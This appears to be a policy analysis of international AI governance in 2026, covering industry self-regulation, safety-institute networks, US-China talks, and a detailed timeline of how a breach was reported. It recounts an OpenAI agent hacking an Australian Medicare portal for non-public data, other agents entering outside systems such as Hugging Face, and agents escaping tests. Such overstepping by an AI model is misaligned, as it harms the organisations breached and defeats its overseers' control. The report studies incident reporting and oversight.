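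The companies modeled the planned Authority on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokers to belong. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The planned Authority would have no government oversight, so it would lack FINRA's main safeguard against simply protecting its members.

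The Authority could still be useful. Private evaluators often get too little time and information from developers, and a common rule on auditors' access could give them more of both. If the companies adopted the Network's methods, their reports would also be easier to compare with those of national institutes. The danger is that a company would offer a certificate from the Authority in place of a test by a public institute. The company would then be choosing an evaluator it had helped to design. In the two-evaluator example, letting a developer choose the weaker evaluator doubled the share of dangerous models released.

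Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticized it. The effect on oversight depends largely on whether governments treat the Authority's certificates as a minimum or as a substitute for regulation.

Before the Authority, the companies wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Authority did not grow out of competition among international bodies, and American domestic politics explains its private form better than WAICO or the Network does.

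### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

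Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds details from press reports and OpenAI's account.

- 18 June: the agent enters the portal. It is already the early morning of 19 June in Canberra.
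- 12 August: OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date, after a review of "billions" of past runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.
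- 19 September: by about this date, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know.
- 22 September: Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details.

About 93 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover and document what its agent had done, then another 29 to send the email. The Australian government took the last nine to pass the message on internally. An international alert system could not have shortened the first stage, because there was no warning to send yet. Even a perfect system could therefore have removed at most about 40% of the delay, while better monitoring at OpenAI could have removed more.

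The Network was the most natural route for a warning. The United States and Australia are both members, and OpenAI has had a testing agreement with the American institute since 2024. OpenAI could have told the American institute, which could have told its Australian counterpart the same day. But the Network's members had dropped incident monitoring from their plans in 2024, and none of its published rules required anyone to pass a warning on. Australia's institute heard about the breach from its own government.

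None of the other bodies had a working alert system. The OECD's questionnaires and the UN Panel's reports are too slow to serve as warnings, WAICO includes neither country and had not started work, and Australia's agreement with AISI covers sharing research and good practice. The Call for Control, which asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, appeared two days after the news reached the prime minister's office. According to the released timeline, OpenAI warned Services Australia without going through an international body.

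Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. OpenAI said it waited until it could describe the breach in detail, and conceded that an earlier, provisional warning would have been better. A direct call to the Australian Signals Directorate would have been faster than going through any treaty body and would have needed no new institution.

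None of the bodies was responsible for receiving reports from developers, so this failure can't be blamed on there being too many of them. Merging them would have helped only if the new body had been required to receive reports and developers had been required to send them. Australia's response has been mostly domestic: a taskforce, a rapid review, and more support for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

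The EU's AI Office, a public authority with legal powers, has gone further. It sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents entered other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. One request concerned the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, and the other an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

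The AI Office made the requests after judging that the documents both companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, so the companies may challenge further steps. The requests are still among the firmest responses to a frontier AI incident so far. They resulted from European law, and there is no sign that pressure from another body prompted them.

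### The United States and China in 2026

The largest division in 2026 was between the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Brookings titled its briefing on the summer's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In Shanghai in July, China presented itself as the host of global AI governance. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a New York Magazine feature, argues that America's pursuit of AI dominance and contempt for alliances left a gap that China was happy to fill. It therefore attributes China's success to American withdrawal rather than to any weakness in the Network.

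Each government also suspects the other's motives. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. He wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, but also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). President Trump has argued that regulating AI would help China. Proposals for safety testing are hard to separate from the rivalry between the two countries when the people making them also want to limit a rival's computing power.

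The split continued at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted better communication to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

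Yet after Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments also announced a direct dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calling it an "AI Dialogue", though the two governments' commitments are almost the same.

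Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the plans on 10 November, saying he expected China and the United States to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be the closest the two governments have come in 2026 to discussing evaluation methods, and neither WAICO nor the Network would be involved. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

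The incident channel is still mostly an idea. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Whether the channel works depends on these details. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's system, the developer would need to know whom to tell in Washington, and officials there would need to decide within hours whether to admit it to Beijing. The Medicare case took weeks, even though it involved two allies. The channel would not have helped Australia, since it connects only the United States and China.

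The direct talks might have happened even without the larger bodies, because two nuclear powers with rival AI industries have their own reasons to avoid misunderstandings. The talks therefore don't necessarily show that those bodies are failing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September visit that a formal agreement was probably out of reach and unnecessary. In her view, the two presidents only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging risks to both countries. The talks have met that modest standard, but a public result on testing would be much harder to achieve.

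### Whether WAICO prompted the declarations

Western leaders issued the Call for Control nine weeks after 29 states signed the WAICO agreement, and governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks after that. There is little evidence beyond this timing that they were reacting to China.

Leaders could have responded to WAICO at any time after China publicly proposed it in July 2025, but the Call came in September 2026, soon after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped tests or entered other organisations' systems. The Call refers directly to such incidents. Three of WAICO's signatories also signed the Call, and Xi also wants human control of AI, so the Call would be an odd way to oppose China. The leaders who spoke to Zeff and colleagues were frustrated above all with the United States.

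The Paris Declaration clearly grew out of France's own diplomacy on AI. France had hosted an AI summit in February 2025 and used its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 to put AI on the agenda. The Declaration mentions the Network but not WAICO.

WAICO may still have had some influence. Seeing 29 states sign an agreement in Shanghai might have made a government quicker to accept an invitation from Oslo or Paris, and diplomats rarely put that kind of motive in a joint text. Letters, minutes or interviews could settle the question, but none that point to WAICO have become public. On present evidence, WAICO probably did little to cause the declarations that followed it.

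### Analysts on fragmentation and division of labour

*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Brookings, 2026) describes global AI governance as "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding". In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 argues that part of this growth reflects a deliberate strategy by China. He says China's parallel institutions compete directly with the EU for diplomatic influence, and that China also favours the parts of the UN system that give states more control and civil society less. He calls Serbia's signing of the WAICO agreement a wake-up call for Europe.

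Veronika Blablová, in the same collection, thinks WAICO may be better understood as a way for China to gain partners, steady support for its positions at the UN, and markets for its AI than as mainly a body that sets norms. If so, WAICO and the Network could usefully divide the work, with WAICO handling training and technology while the Network develops test methods. Blablová does not suggest this division herself, and she warns that the spread of Chinese models could deepen a geopolitical divide.

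Caster and Blablová disagree less than it seems, because Caster is mainly concerned with political influence and human rights, and Blablová with what WAICO will do in practice. A country can receive useful training from China and also adopt Chinese ideas about censorship. For evaluation, Blablová's description fits the record better so far, because the bodies have different tasks and the only clear conflict over test requirements comes from national law.

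However, the division of labour leaves a large gap. States have separate bodies for science, methods, training and diplomacy, but none of them covered the Medicare case. Dividing tasks among bodies covers the whole field only if someone checks that every task is assigned, and no body has that role.

### Effects that are too recent to measure

Several of the most important claims about competition between bodies concern things that have barely begun.

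| Claimed effect | Why nobody can measure it yet | What would provide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO weakens or improves testing standards | It has adopted no standard and has no testers | Its first technical rules, and members' use of them |
| The Standards Authority draws developers away from public institutes | It does not appear to have launched | Models with its certificate that no public institute has tested |
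| The US-China channel prevents crises | No alert has become public | Its response to a serious incident, if either side discloses one |
| The Paris repository makes results comparable | The Declaration dates from November 2026 | Published scores with full methods from several countries |
| EU powers change developers' conduct | The Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026 | Changes to a model or its safeguards after a formal request |

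Some of these problems will remain even with more time. If the channel works, both governments may keep its successes secret, and a developer that improves its safeguards after an EU request may say it had planned to do so anyway. Researchers would learn more if institutes recorded now which models they have asked for, when they received them and what each developer did with the results.

The Medicare breach provides a baseline for incident reporting. OpenAI sent its first warning, an email to a public inbox, 29 days after documenting the breach, and the Australian government took nine more days to inform its own AI institute. If another agent breaks into a foreign government's system in 2027, researchers should be able to compare those intervals with the new ones and see whether the warning came through a new international channel.
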